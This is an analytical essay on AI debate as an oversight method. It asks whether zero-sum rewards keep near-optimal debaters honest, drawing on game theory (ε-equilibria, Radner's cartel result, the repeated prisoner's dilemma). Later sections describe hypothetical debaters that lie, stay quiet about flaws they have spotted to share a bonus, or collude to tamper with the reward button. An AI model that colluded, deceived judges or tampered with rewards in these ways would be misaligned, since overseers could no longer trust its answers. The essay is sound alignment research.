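# Whether zero-sum structure protects AI debate from dishonesty in approximate equilibria

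## Debate as a zero-sum game and what near-optimal play means

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two models argue over an answer before a judge, usually a human, whose verdict supplies the reward for training both models. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and argued on game-theoretic grounds that optimal play should be truthful, because a debater who lies gives the opponent something to expose. But training produces near-optimal players at best, and in some games near-optimal players behave in ways that optimal players never would. Debate might be protected from this problem by its zero-sum reward, under which whatever one debater wins, the other loses.

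### The debate game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge simple instructions, such as picking whoever said the most useful true thing. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning. Once the debaters are trained, a user can skip the arguments and read only the opening answer.

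Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose which answer to defend, and both may defend the same one. A debater who gives a false answer therefore does so as part of its strategy, not because the rules assigned it the false side.

The paper's running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. It follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to her first answer.

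The case for honesty rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the claim holds and Alice gives a false answer. Bob, who is about as capable as Alice, can find a flaw in it and show it to the judge. Alice may defend the answer with a second falsehood, but Bob can attack that one too, and each exchange narrows the dispute until it reaches a statement simple enough for the judge to check. A debater that wants to win should therefore tell the truth, because a false answer loses to the best reply and a true one survives every attack. Irving and colleagues say whether the claim holds is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by setting. If it does hold, they hope that in every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

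The 2018 theorem assumes that the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Under these assumptions, optimal play over polynomially many turns settles any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem does not cover play that is only near-optimal. Counting the primes up to a large number shows how one debater can expose another's false claim. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false as well, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half again, and after about n halvings for an n-bit number, the dispute concerns one integer, which the judge can test. Later protocols do not require unlimited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and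 colleagues, 2026) traces their history before presenting a new protocol.

### Value, equilibrium and their approximate versions

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines a debate as a two-player game in which the second player's payoff is the negative of the first's. Win probabilities sum to 1, but subtracting one half from each makes them sum to 0 without changing how strategies compare. The scale of the payoffs does matter when comparing papers. Kovařík and Carey use payoffs from −1 to 1, so a win probability p becomes 2p − 1, and a drop of two percentage points in win rate becomes a payoff loss of 0.04.

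The definitions below take a debate in which the rules favour neither side.

| Term | Definition | In win probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum game | Whatever one player gains, the other loses | Alice's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, and Bob's falls from 50% to 40% |
| Value (v) | The payoff that a side can guarantee with optimal play | Each debater has a strategy that wins at least 50% against any opponent, so v = 0.5 |
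| Exact (Nash) equilibrium | A pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone | Each wins 50%, and no change by one debater alone lifts its share |
| ε-optimal strategy | A strategy that guarantees at least v − ε against any opponent | With ε = 0.02, it wins at least 48% whoever the opponent is |
| ε-equilibrium | A pair of strategies in which neither player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone | Alice wins 49% and could reach 51%; Bob wins 51% and could reach 53%; ε = 0.02 |

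The quantity ε is the slack in the players' strategies: the most that a player could still gain by playing differently.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each side in a zero-sum game has a single value it can guarantee. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) give a short proof for finite games in the chapter *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory* of their textbook *Multiagent Systems*. In any exact equilibrium, Alice earns at least the best payoff she could guarantee, since otherwise she would switch to the strategy that guarantees it. She also can't earn more than that. Bob is playing a best reply, which in a zero-sum game is the reply that hurts Alice most, so her equilibrium strategy guarantees what she earns. Each player's payoff is therefore the same in every exact equilibrium. In a debate where a coin flip decides who speaks first and the rules otherwise treat the two debaters alike,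 symmetry fixes the value at an even chance of winning.

ε-optimality is a stricter condition than belonging to an ε-equilibrium. An ε-optimal strategy must come within ε of the game's value against every opponent, whereas an ε-equilibrium concerns two particular strategies played against each other. In the last row of the table, Bob could reach 53% against Alice's current strategy, so it guarantees her only 47%. That is 0.03 below the value, even though the pair's slack is 0.02.

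Some games have near-optimal strategies but no optimal one. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024), the source of the table's definition of ε-optimality, discusses a game in which a player hiding behind a bush wants to run home and an opponent has a single snowball. In each round the player hides or runs, and the opponent waits or throws. A throw at a hiding player wastes the snowball, and a throw at a running player wins the game for the opponent. Running with probability ε in each round gets the player home with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the opponent does. The value is therefore 1, but no strategy attains it. Running with probability 1/100 in each round guarantees at least a 99% chance of getting home, but never running guarantees nothing, because the opponent can wait for ever, so two nearly identical strategies can have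 very different guaranteed payoffs.

Debates limit the number and length of statements, so they are finite games, and every finite game has an optimal strategy. Near-optimal play is still relevant because training does not find the optimum.

### Dishonest moves, slack and error

A dishonest move is an answer or claim that is false by the standard the protocol exists to enforce. That standard is arithmetic in the prime-counting debate and, in the holiday debate, the verdict the judge would reach after hearing every relevant argument. Whether a move is dishonest does not depend on intent. A model that states a wrong count because it miscalculated makes the same move as a model that has the right count and states another, and both get the same reward because the judge reads the same words. Some misleading conduct falls outside the definition, since a debater who picks true but unrepresentative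 evidence makes a dishonest move only if the answer it supports is false.

Papers on debate use the letter epsilon both for slack, as above, and for error in the answers that debate produces. Confusing the two makes the existing guarantees look stronger than they are. Kovařík and Carey use epsilon for error. They measure how far the winning answer deviates from the truth, for instance 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, and they call a debate ε-truth-promoting if this deviation is at most ε in every exact equilibrium, for every possible state of the world and every dialogue that equilibrium play can produce. A weaker version bounds only the average deviation. Both versions assume that the players are exactly optimal, so even if a debate is 0.1-truth-promoting, or perfectly truth-promoting, that guarantees nothing about debaters who fall 0.1 short of optimal play.

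The error in a debate's outcome can be large even when both debaters play optimally. Kovařík and Carey study feature debate, a simple model in which each debater reveals one true fact per turn and earns more the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of N + 1 switches are on. Each switch is on with probability one half, and each debater has N turns. As long as one switch remains hidden, the judge's belief stays at one half. Neither debater can reveal all the switches alone, and either can refuse to help, so the only optimal answer is one half. The true answer is either yes (1) or no (0), so the optimal answer is always wrong by one half. Better training would not remove this error, because the debaters are already playing optimally.

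The one experiment in the 2018 paper gives similar but less clear evidence. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier, which served as the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it reached 59.4% accuracy. They then let an honest player and a liar take turns choosing the pixels, with the liar committed in advance to a false digit. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, and on the other 11.1% at least one lie won. Both players chose their moves by a search of 10,000 simulated continuations, which only approximates optimal play, so suboptimal moves may account for part of the 11.1%. But the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, which Irving and colleagues think is probably an artefact of the rules. Players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest player could not show the judge a black spot where an 8 would be white. A false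 answer can therefore be optimal when the rules keep decisive evidence from the judge.

A debater can also have slack without making a dishonest move. For example, a debater who answers every question truthfully but overlooks a rebuttal that would have raised its win rate from 46% to 50% has a slack of 0.04.

Since neither slack nor the error rate determines the other, a guarantee for trained debaters needs a result that connects them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves one for its protocol, using α for slack and ε for error. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds to it. If α is below a threshold that depends on ε and on the structure of the argument, the debater who commits first answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. For ε = 0.01, that means more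 than 95% of questions. How useful the result is in practice depends on how small the threshold is. Below, ε again denotes slack, and γ denotes the error rate, the share of questions that a debater answers wrongly.

### The neighbourhood of equilibrium

From the start, Irving and colleagues worried about debate partly because no practical system can reach optimal play, so what matters is approximately optimal play. They hoped that debaters near an equilibrium would still try to be honest and convincing, sometimes missing arguments but not intentionally misleading the judge, though they called this hope "far from a solid argument". They thought it likely that someone could add randomness to their theoretical models to define and study approximately optimal play. They also separated the question of whether such play is truthful from whether practical training can find it.

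According to the same passage, behaviour near equilibrium depends critically on the judge and the judge's instructions, in particular on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with seeing flaws pointed out. A debater whose play is near-optimal can give up only a little of its chance of winning. It can seldom risk a falsehood if being exposed would remove most of that chance, but it can tell many if the judge barely penalises exposed flaws.

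Kovařík and Carey leave sub-optimal debaters to future work, but they expect new kinds of fallacious argument, stronger debaters who win from the weaker side, and losing debaters who deliberately complicate the game to increase the variance of the result. Irving and colleagues describe this last tactic in Go, where a player who is behind starts a large fight, and they note that lying could serve the same purpose in a debate. They suggest a graded score instead of a win or loss, so that a gamble that worsens the expected result also reduces the reward.

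Another remedy would be to reward both debaters when both seem honest. Irving and colleagues reject it because the game would no longer be zero-sum, and the debaters could then agree on false statements that sound consistent. Keeping the game zero-sum removes that incentive in exact equilibria. It is less obvious whether it also does so in approximate equilibria, since the economist Roy Radner showed that near-optimal players in some other games can sustain cooperation that no exact equilibrium allows.

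Similar payoffs do not imply similar behaviour, either. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues point out in *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games* that a game's ε-equilibria may be far from its exact equilibrium strategies, in which case predicting how people will play may be impossible even in principle. They call a game "approximation stable" if every ε-equilibrium is close to an exact one, and the definition of a debate does not guarantee this property. We therefore need to ask both whether near-optimal play can move a debater's win rate noticeably above or below the value of the game, and whether a debater can make dishonest moves while keeping its win rate within ε of the best it could achieve.

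## Radner's result: cooperation that only approximate equilibrium allows

Firms that sell the same product earn the most in total if they all hold back output to keep the price high, but each can then earn more by selling beyond its share. Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980) shows that if such firms compete for a long but finite number of periods, and each settles for slightly less than its maximum profit, they can maintain a cartel that perfectly optimising firms could not. We can call it a Radner effect when an ε-equilibrium with small ε sustains behaviour that no exact equilibrium sustains.

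### Firms that compete for a fixed number of periods

Radner started from a model that Augustin Cournot introduced in 1838. A fixed number of firms make the same good, each chooses how much to produce, and total output determines the price. In the exact equilibrium of a single period, called the Cournot equilibrium, firms produce more and earn less than they would in a cartel, because each one ignores that its extra output hurts the others by lowering the price.

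In Radner's version, the firms play this game T times without a binding contract. A strategy sets a firm's output in each period as a function of what every firm has produced so far (Vienneau, 2013, *Perfect Competition Is The Same As Monopoly If You Do The Math*). If one firm breaks the cartel, the others can therefore respond by raising their own output.

That threat fails among exact optimisers who know when the game ends. In the last period a firm has no later retaliation to fear, so every firm produces its Cournot output. Since earlier behaviour cannot change that outcome, firms have no reason to restrict output in the second-to-last period either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Eswaran and Lewis (1983), in *Collusive Behaviour in Finite Repeated Games with Bonding*, call this unravelling and find it unsatisfactory. Intuitively, rivals who meet many times are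 more likely to cooperate, and the last few of many periods should hardly affect what firms do in the first.

Radner looked instead at ε-equilibria in which the slack applies to each firm's average profit per period. In Radner's summary, if the industry's lifetime is long compared with the number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which the cartel lasts for any given duration. If the number of firms is large compared with the lifetime, every ε-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome, in which firms act as if they had no influence on the price. Eswaran and Lewis add that the cartel can last all T periods if firms average their profits over the whole horizon, but not if they average only over the periods that remain.

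In a simple example, the more firms there are, the longer the industry must last to keep the average gain from cheating small. Suppose production costs nothing, firms can expand without limit, and the price equals 1 minus the average output per firm, so the market grows in step with the number of firms, n. In a cartel, each firm produces 1/2 and earns 1/4 per period. A firm that cheats in the last period does best to produce (n + 1)/4, which raises its profit by (n − 1)²/(16n). This gain is about 0.03 with two firms, 0.51 with ten and 6.1 with a hundred, because one firm in a large market can expand a lot before the price falls much. For the gain averaged over all periods to stay within a slack of 0.01, the industry must last at least 4 periods with two firms, 51 with ten and 613 with a hundred.

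### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict between joint and individual gain, with only two players and two choices. Alice and Bob simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives Alice's payoff, and Bob's follows by symmetry.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 5 | 1 |

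Defecting earns Alice 2 points more than cooperating if Bob cooperates, and 1 point more if Bob defects. So in a single round both defect and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Now suppose they play 100 rounds, see each other's choice after every round, and care about their average payoff per round.

By backward induction, exact optimisers defect in every round. Nothing follows round 100, so both players defect in it, whatever has happened before. In round 99, both know that the next round will bring mutual defection regardless, so they defect again, because a player who cooperated would lose at least 1 point and gain nothing later. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn, so each player averages 1 point per round.

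Backward induction assumes that players would choose optimally even in situations that their own strategies rule out, but its conclusion holds without that assumption. If someone sometimes cooperated in an exact equilibrium, there would be a last round in which that could happen. The player cooperating in that round could defect instead and gain at least 1 point. By defecting in every later round, the player would still get at least 1 point in each, which is all that the equilibrium would have paid. Switching would therefore be profitable, so the pair of strategies could not be an equilibrium. Friedman and Oprea (2012) write in *A Continuous Dilemma* that John Nash was apparently the first to notice, in private correspondence, that finite repetition leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium.

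Suppose instead that each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If both players use it, they cooperate in all 100 rounds and average 3 each. To see how much Alice could gain by doing something else, let her defect for the first time in round k. She has earned 3 points in each of the k − 1 rounds before that, she gets 5 in round k, and she can get no more than 1 in each of the 100 − k rounds that remain, because Bob now always defects. Her total is

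3(k − 1) + 5 + (100 − k) = 102 + 2k.

If she defects in round 1, she ends with 104 points, an average of 1.04, and if she waits until round 50, she averages 2.02. Defecting in round 99 gives her 300 points, the same as cooperating throughout. Only defecting in round 100 gives her more, with 302 points and an average of 3.02. Her best deviation raises her average by 0.02, so two grim-trigger players are in an ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.02.

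Cooperation can also stop earlier. If both players plan to cooperate through round k and defect afterward, or sooner if the other does, the best deviation is to defect in round k, which again gains 2 points. Every k from 1 to 100 therefore gives an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.02, and the average payoff ranges from 1.02 to 3 in steps of 0.02. These strategy pairs correspond to Radner's cartels of any given duration. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, so near-optimal play allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

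Friedman and Oprea find a stronger argument for cooperation in a later paper by Radner (1986), which considers a player who does not know when the other will defect. With the payoffs above, a player who plans to defect only in the last round earns at most 3 points less (0.03 per round) than the best reply, whichever round the other player has chosen for defecting. A player who defects from the start can lose much more. Against grim trigger, that player earns 104 points, 198 less than the 302 earned by the best reply. Defecting late is therefore close to optimal whatever the other player's timing, and Friedman and Oprea take this as a reason to expect mutual cooperation to prevail.

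### What the effect needs

Cooperation in this example depends on three conditions. Both players want to keep a joint surplus, averaging payoffs over the rounds makes the loss from not playing a best response small, and the game gets longer while ε stays fixed.

Retaliation deters defection because of the surplus, the 2 points per round by which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection for each player. A player who defects in round 50 gains 2 points at once and then loses 2 in each of the next 50 rounds. If mutual cooperation gave each player only 0.5 points per round, Alice would gain 4.5 points by defecting in round 1 and another 0.5 in every later round, because mutual defection would give her more than mutual cooperation. Her average gain would be 0.54 per round over 100 rounds and would stay above 0.5 however long the game lasted, so no small ε could sustain cooperation. A zero-sum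 game cannot contain a surplus that benefits both players.

Averaging matters because defecting in the last round is worth 2 points however long the game is, which comes to 0.2 per round over 10 rounds but only 0.0002 over 10,000. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, criticise ε-equilibrium for this reason, since a loss that is small on average may be large in total. With ε = 0.02 and 10,000 rounds, a player could pass up 200 points and still count as near-optimal. When both players use grim trigger, neither ever passes up more than 2 points. But if neither player would pass up as much as 1 point over the whole game, no pair of non-random strategies could produce cooperation in any round, because whoever cooperates last could gain at least 1 point by defecting there.

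A longer game makes it easier to cooperate to the end only if the number of rounds grows faster than ε shrinks. If ε halved every time the number of rounds doubled, the total payoff that a player was willing to pass up would stay the same.

### The order of limits

Radner's result holds for any positive ε. That seems to contradict a theorem about finite games in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003). The theorem concerns non-random strategies that are within ε of optimal after every history of play. When ε is small enough, the only such strategies are those that backward induction allows, which in the prisoner's dilemma means constant defection.

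Mailath and colleagues explain that their theorem fixes the game and then lets ε shrink, whereas Radner lengthens the game as ε shrinks, fast enough that the averaged value of defecting in the last period stays below ε. The thresholds for the payoffs used here are as follows.

| Rounds | Smallest ε for which grim trigger is an ε-equilibrium | ε below which non-random strategies never cooperate |
|---|---|---|
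| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Players with a slack of ε = 0.001 cannot cooperate at all in a game of 100 rounds, but they can cooperate in every round of a game of 2,000. A small ε is therefore not enough to exclude the effect. What matters is how ε times the number of rounds compares with what a player gains from a single defection. At 100 rounds the product is 0.1 points, far less than the gain from any defection, and at 2,000 rounds it is 2 points, exactly the gain from defecting at the end.

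Between the two thresholds in the table, players can still cooperate if they plan a different ending. Suppose Alice and Bob both cooperate for 98 rounds. In round 99 Alice cooperates while Bob defects, and in round 100 they swap roles. If either departs from the plan, both defect for the rest of the game. Each averages 2.99 points per round. Alice has no better reply, because defecting in round 99 would lose her the 5 points she gets in round 100. Bob could gain only 1 point, by defecting in round 100 as well, so the pair is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. Halving the slack from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers each player's average payoff by only 0.01.

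### Extensions and evidence

Benoît and Krishna use the ending of a game in a similar way to prove a much more general result. For games that repeat without end, "folk theorems" show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that pays each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves such a theorem for all two-player games. In the example above, the theorem covers every feasible pair of averages greater than 1. To extend this result to long finite games, Benoît and Krishna begin with the final rounds. Near-optimal players can end the game in several ways, some worse for a given player than others, and the threat of a worse ending deters that player from deviating earlier. Joining several such endings makes the threat as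 large as necessary.

Their theorem is stronger than Radner's because it limits the total loss as well as the average, which meets their own objection to averages. The same limit on the total holds for every outcome and every length of game. They also present a theorem by Chou and Geanakoplos in which the limit on the total can be as small as one likes. It applies to games where players choose from a continuous range, as firms do when they set output, and where the one-round equilibrium is inefficient. A firm can hold its last-period output slightly below the Cournot level, which costs it almost nothing and helps its rivals noticeably more, and withholding even this slight favour can serve as the first threat. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, likewise finds that in smooth games a very small ε supports full cooperation until very near the end.

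Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*, first published in 1983, cut an endless game off after a finite number of periods. They show that as the cut-off moves later and ε shrinks, the limits of the shortened game's ε-equilibria are the exact equilibria of the endless game. The result requires that events in the distant future have little effect on payoffs, as when payoffs are bounded and players discount later ones. The cooperation that Radner found in long finite games thus corresponds to cooperation that is exactly optimal in an endless game, where there is no last round from which it could unravel. *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (1986), by the same economists, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for approximating a game's equilibria in this way by ε-equilibria of games with fewer strategies.

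Eswaran and Lewis obtain cooperation in exact equilibrium by having each firm post a small bond at the start, which it loses if it ever breaks the cartel. In their model firms discount future profits, and the bond they need becomes arbitrarily small as the game gets longer. In the 100-round example, a bond of 2 points would cancel the gain from defecting in the last round and make grim trigger an exact equilibrium. The slack in Radner's result can therefore be read as a very small difference between the stated payoffs and the true ones, under which players who optimise perfectly would behave in the same way.

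Friedman and Oprea tested whether people cooperate more when a game has more stages. Pairs of students played 60-second prisoner's dilemmas, with the same potential payoffs whether they could choose once, several times or at any moment. After 12 periods with changing partners, the rate of mutual cooperation was zero when they chose only once, about 30% with eight stages and close to 80% when they could switch at any moment. In further sessions with 2 to 60 stages, cooperation rose with the number of stages, and at 60 it was close to the rate with free switching. A model based on ε-equilibrium had predicted this pattern.

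The experiment supports the idea that more rounds make cooperation easier for imperfect optimisers, but it does not establish that slack is the cause. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance of facing an irrational opponent can also sustain cooperation in a long finite game, even when the rational players optimise exactly. Friedman and Oprea cite an earlier experiment that counts against the irrational-opponent explanation. In that experiment, cooperation declined steadily instead of collapsing, and some players still cooperated in the last round.

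## What the zero-sum property rules out

Radner's cartel works because every firm earns more when all of them restrict output. Debaters can't both gain in this way, since every point of win rate that Alice gains is one that Bob loses. A short proof shows that this limits how far near-optimal play can move either debater's payoff from the value of the game.

### The payoff bound

Let W(a, b) be the probability that Alice wins when she plays strategy a and Bob plays strategy b. Bob wins with probability 1 − W(a, b). Let v be the value of the game to Alice, and let a* and b* be optimal strategies for Alice and Bob. Then W(a*, b) is at least v whatever Bob plays, and W(a, b*) is at most v whatever Alice plays.

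Now suppose that (a, b) is an ε-equilibrium. Alice could switch to a*, which would give her at least v. No switch gains her more than ε, so she must already have at least v − ε:

W(a, b) ≥ W(a*, b) − ε ≥ v − ε.

Bob could switch to b*, which would hold Alice to v or less. That switch can't gain him more than ε either, so Alice can't be winning more than v + ε:

W(a, b) ≤ W(a, b*) + ε ≤ v + ε.

Each debater's payoff is therefore within ε of its value. The same reasoning shows how Alice's strategy fares against opponents other than b. If Bob changes to any other strategy b′, he gains at most ε, so Alice loses at most ε from a payoff that was at least v − ε:

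W(a, b′) ≥ W(a, b) − ε ≥ v − 2ε.

Alice's strategy therefore guarantees her at least her value minus 2ε against any opponent, and Bob's does the same for him. In an even debate with ε = 0.02, each debater wins between 48% and 52% of the time against the other, and at least 46% of the time against any opponent.

The two strategies can't both fall 2ε short of the value. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020) measures closeness to equilibrium by the "Nash gap", which here is the most Alice could win against Bob's strategy minus the least her own strategy guarantees. The gap equals the sum of what each debater could gain by switching, so it is at most 2ε. It also equals the sum of the two strategies' shortfalls. In the earlier example with a slack of 2 points, Alice's strategy falls 3 points short of the value. Bob's falls only 1 point short,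 because Alice could reach no more than 51% against it, so the shortfalls add up to 4 points, twice the slack.

The payoff bound also holds if the debaters coordinate through a shared random signal, as two copies of one model might. Alice can ignore the signal and play a*, which earns her at least v whatever Bob does.

### Mixing strategies from different equilibria

Suppose two training runs end in ε-equilibria (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), and we pair Alice from the first run with Bob from the second. Her strategy guarantees her a payoff of at least v − 2ε, where v is the value of the game, and his holds any opponent to at most v + 2ε. Alice therefore gets at least v − 2ε and could get at most v + 2ε by switching strategies, so she could gain at most 4ε. The same holds for Bob, so the new pair is a 4ε-equilibrium. If both original equilibria are exact, the new pair is also an exact equilibrium.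 The lecture notes *2-Player Zero Sum Games* prove this exact case directly.

A small example reaches the limit. The table gives Alice's chance of winning.

| | Bob plays b₁ | Bob plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a₁ | 49% | 48% |
| Alice plays a₂ | 50% | 51% |
| Alice plays a₃ | 47% | 52% |

The value is 50%, because Alice wins at least 50% with a₂ and at most 50% against b₁. In both (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), each player could gain exactly 1 percentage point by switching, so ε = 0.01. But in (a₁, b₂), Alice wins 48% and could win 52% by switching to a₃, a gain of 4 points.

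Pairing strategies from different approximate equilibria can do much more damage without the zero-sum property. In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger and constant defection each belong to an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.02, yet a player who meets grim trigger with constant defection earns 1.98 points per round less than the best reply would. In a zero-sum debate, a strategy from an approximate equilibrium still guarantees a debater nearly the value of the game against opponents it has never met. Conversely, if each debater's strategy guarantees its value to within ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) proves a similar equivalence for slack measured as a percentage of the payoff, with a factor of 3 in place of 2.

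### Radner's conditions in a debate

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma raised each player's average payoff from 1 point to 3 with a slack of only 0.02, a gain 100 times the slack. In a zero-sum game, a player's payoff can't differ from their value by more than the slack. If an arrangement raises Alice's win rate 10 percentage points above her value, Bob's falls 10 points below his, and he can recover the loss by playing b*. He would therefore accept the arrangement only if his slack were at least 0.1.

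Threats of retaliation can't enforce an agreement either. The worst Alice can do to Bob is play optimally, which leaves him his value of the game, and he could have had that without any agreement. Two-player folk theorems sustain payoffs that give each player more than their opponent could hold them to, but no payoffs in a zero-sum game do that for both players. Stronger enforcement doesn't help. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) presents a mechanism that uses deposits from the players to restore cooperation in finitely repeated games. It can sustain any payoffs that leave every player better off than in an equilibrium of a single round, but a zero-sum game has no such payoffs.

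The second and third conditions for Radner's effect were that payoffs are averaged over many rounds and that the number of rounds grows while the slack stays fixed. A series of zero-sum debates scored by average win rate is also a zero-sum game. Its value is still v, because each side can play its optimal strategy in every debate regardless of what happened before. By the proof above, average payoffs therefore stay within ε of v however many debates there are. Irving and colleagues make the corresponding point about optimal play when they consider debaters that use information from past debates. They argue that treating each debate as separate does at least as well as any equilibrium of the series.

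Individual debates can still depart from the average. Suppose Alice deliberately loses the odd-numbered debates in a series of 100 and Bob the even-numbered ones, and both play optimally for the rest of the series once either refuses. Each wins half the debates, as they would under optimal play. Alice gains nothing by refusing, and Bob can gain only half a win, or 0.005 per debate, so turn-taking is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.005. Exact optimisers would not keep to it, because Bob would refuse to lose the last debate, Alice would then refuse to lose the one before it, and so on back to the first. The zero-sum property therefore rules out a Radner effect on payoffs but not on conduct. However, turn-taking earns neither debater more than optimal play would, so the reward gives them no reason to start, and debaters with no memory of earlier debates could not keep it up.

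### More than two debaters

The proof works only for exactly two players. Li and Kendall (2015), in *On Nash Equilibrium and Evolutionarily Stable States*, add the police as a third player to a prisoner's dilemma, with a payoff equal to the prisoners' combined loss. If both prisoners defect, each gets −3 and the police get 6. If both cooperate, all three get 0. A prisoner who defects alone gets 1. The police also have a choice, but one option is always better for them, and these figures assume they take it. Li and Kendall show that when the game is repeated endlessly, the prisoners can sustain cooperation at the expense of the police.

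A long finite version of the game produces the full Radner effect. If the prisoners play grim trigger over 100 rounds, the best deviation for either one is to defect in the last round, which gains 1 point, or 0.01 per round. The police get 0 per round instead of the 6 they get under backward induction. That shift is 600 times the slack, even though the payoffs always sum to zero. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, shows that in many-player zero-sum games built from two-player games, even exact equilibria lose the guarantees of two-player zero-sum games. Payoffs can differ between equilibria, and an equilibrium strategy need not guarantee its player anything close to the equilibrium payoff.

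*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives an example in which debaters choose in turn between the true answer and a false one, then argue before a judge, who picks one debater as the winner. In one version, truth is slightly easier to argue for, and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. They all tell the truth if their number is even and all lie if it is odd. With an even number, a tied debate goes to the truth, because truth is easier to defend. With an odd number, a debater who can break a tie shares the prize with equally many others either way, so they choose the false answer because they slightly prefer a wrong verdict. The earlier debaters anticipate this. Because of this preference, the debaters' rewards don't sum exactly to a constant, but their shares of the prize do, and that alone doesn't determine what they say.

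### Rewards that do not cancel out

If rewards don't sum to a constant, the bound weakens by the amount the debaters can earn together beyond what each can guarantee alone. Suppose Alice can guarantee herself A, Bob can guarantee himself B, and together they can earn at most S. In an ε-equilibrium Bob gets at least B − ε, so Alice gets at most S − B + ε. She also gets at least A − ε, so her payoff lies in a range of width S − A − B + 2ε. In a zero-sum game S equals A + B, so the width is 2ε.

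A bonus paid to both debaters when both seem honest lets them gain together, so Irving and colleagues expect it to invite collusion. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the judge can reward only the appearance of it. Debate also relies on each debater pointing out flaws in the other's arguments, which Irving and colleagues conclude requires an adversarial game.

Suppose each debater receives an extra 0.1 if the judge thinks both were honest. Bob notices that Alice's answer is false, and exposing it would raise his chance of winning from 50% to 55%. He would gain 0.05 and forfeit 0.1, so he keeps quiet. Both debaters could be playing exactly optimally, which makes this worse than a Radner effect, where cooperation depends on players accepting slightly less than their best payoff.

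Even if the scores sum to a constant, both debaters can gain from cooperating when they pursue something other than the score. Irving and colleagues mention a debater that hacks the debating environment so that both sides win forever. A commenter on *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a blog post by Vojtěch Kovařík, imagines that one debater has learned to want a human finger at the reward button while the other wants no electricity to flow through the button's wire. The two could work together to persuade the human to cut the wire and then press the button. Different beliefs can have the same effect. Kovařík gives the example of a person who thinks a piece of food is chocolate and an enemy who thinks it is poison, so both are happy for the first to eat it. He expects that using copies of a single model would remove most of these cases.

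### The dispute over non-zero-sum scoring

In a post, Kovařík calls fully adversarial rewards critical when people use debate to check whether an AI's answer is safe. Suppose a debater sees a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but Kovařík argues that doing so becomes counterproductive if confusion makes both debaters lose. More generally, any departure from fully adversarial rewards is likely to make debaters weigh exposing a flaw against preserving their combined reward. Kovařík allows that other uses of argument, such as improving a judge's reasoning, might benefit from rewards that are not fully adversarial.

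Abram Demski reached the opposite conclusion in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In Demski's version, the judge scores each turn. A debater who makes an apparently decisive rebuttal gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, while a debater who concedes loses no further points. This is meant to make a beaten debater concede. Suppose a debater with no honest reply left considers a false one, which the opponent will refute with probability r. If a refuted debater loses only 1 point, so that the scores cancel, the false reply is worth 1 − r on average. That is never worse than conceding, and it is better whenever the opponent might miss the flaw or the debate might end first. With a penalty of 2, the false reply is worth 1 − 2r, so conceding is better once r exceeds one half. Demski therefore called honesty a weak equilibrium under zero-sum scoring of each turn, since any imperfection in play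 gives debaters a reason to lie.

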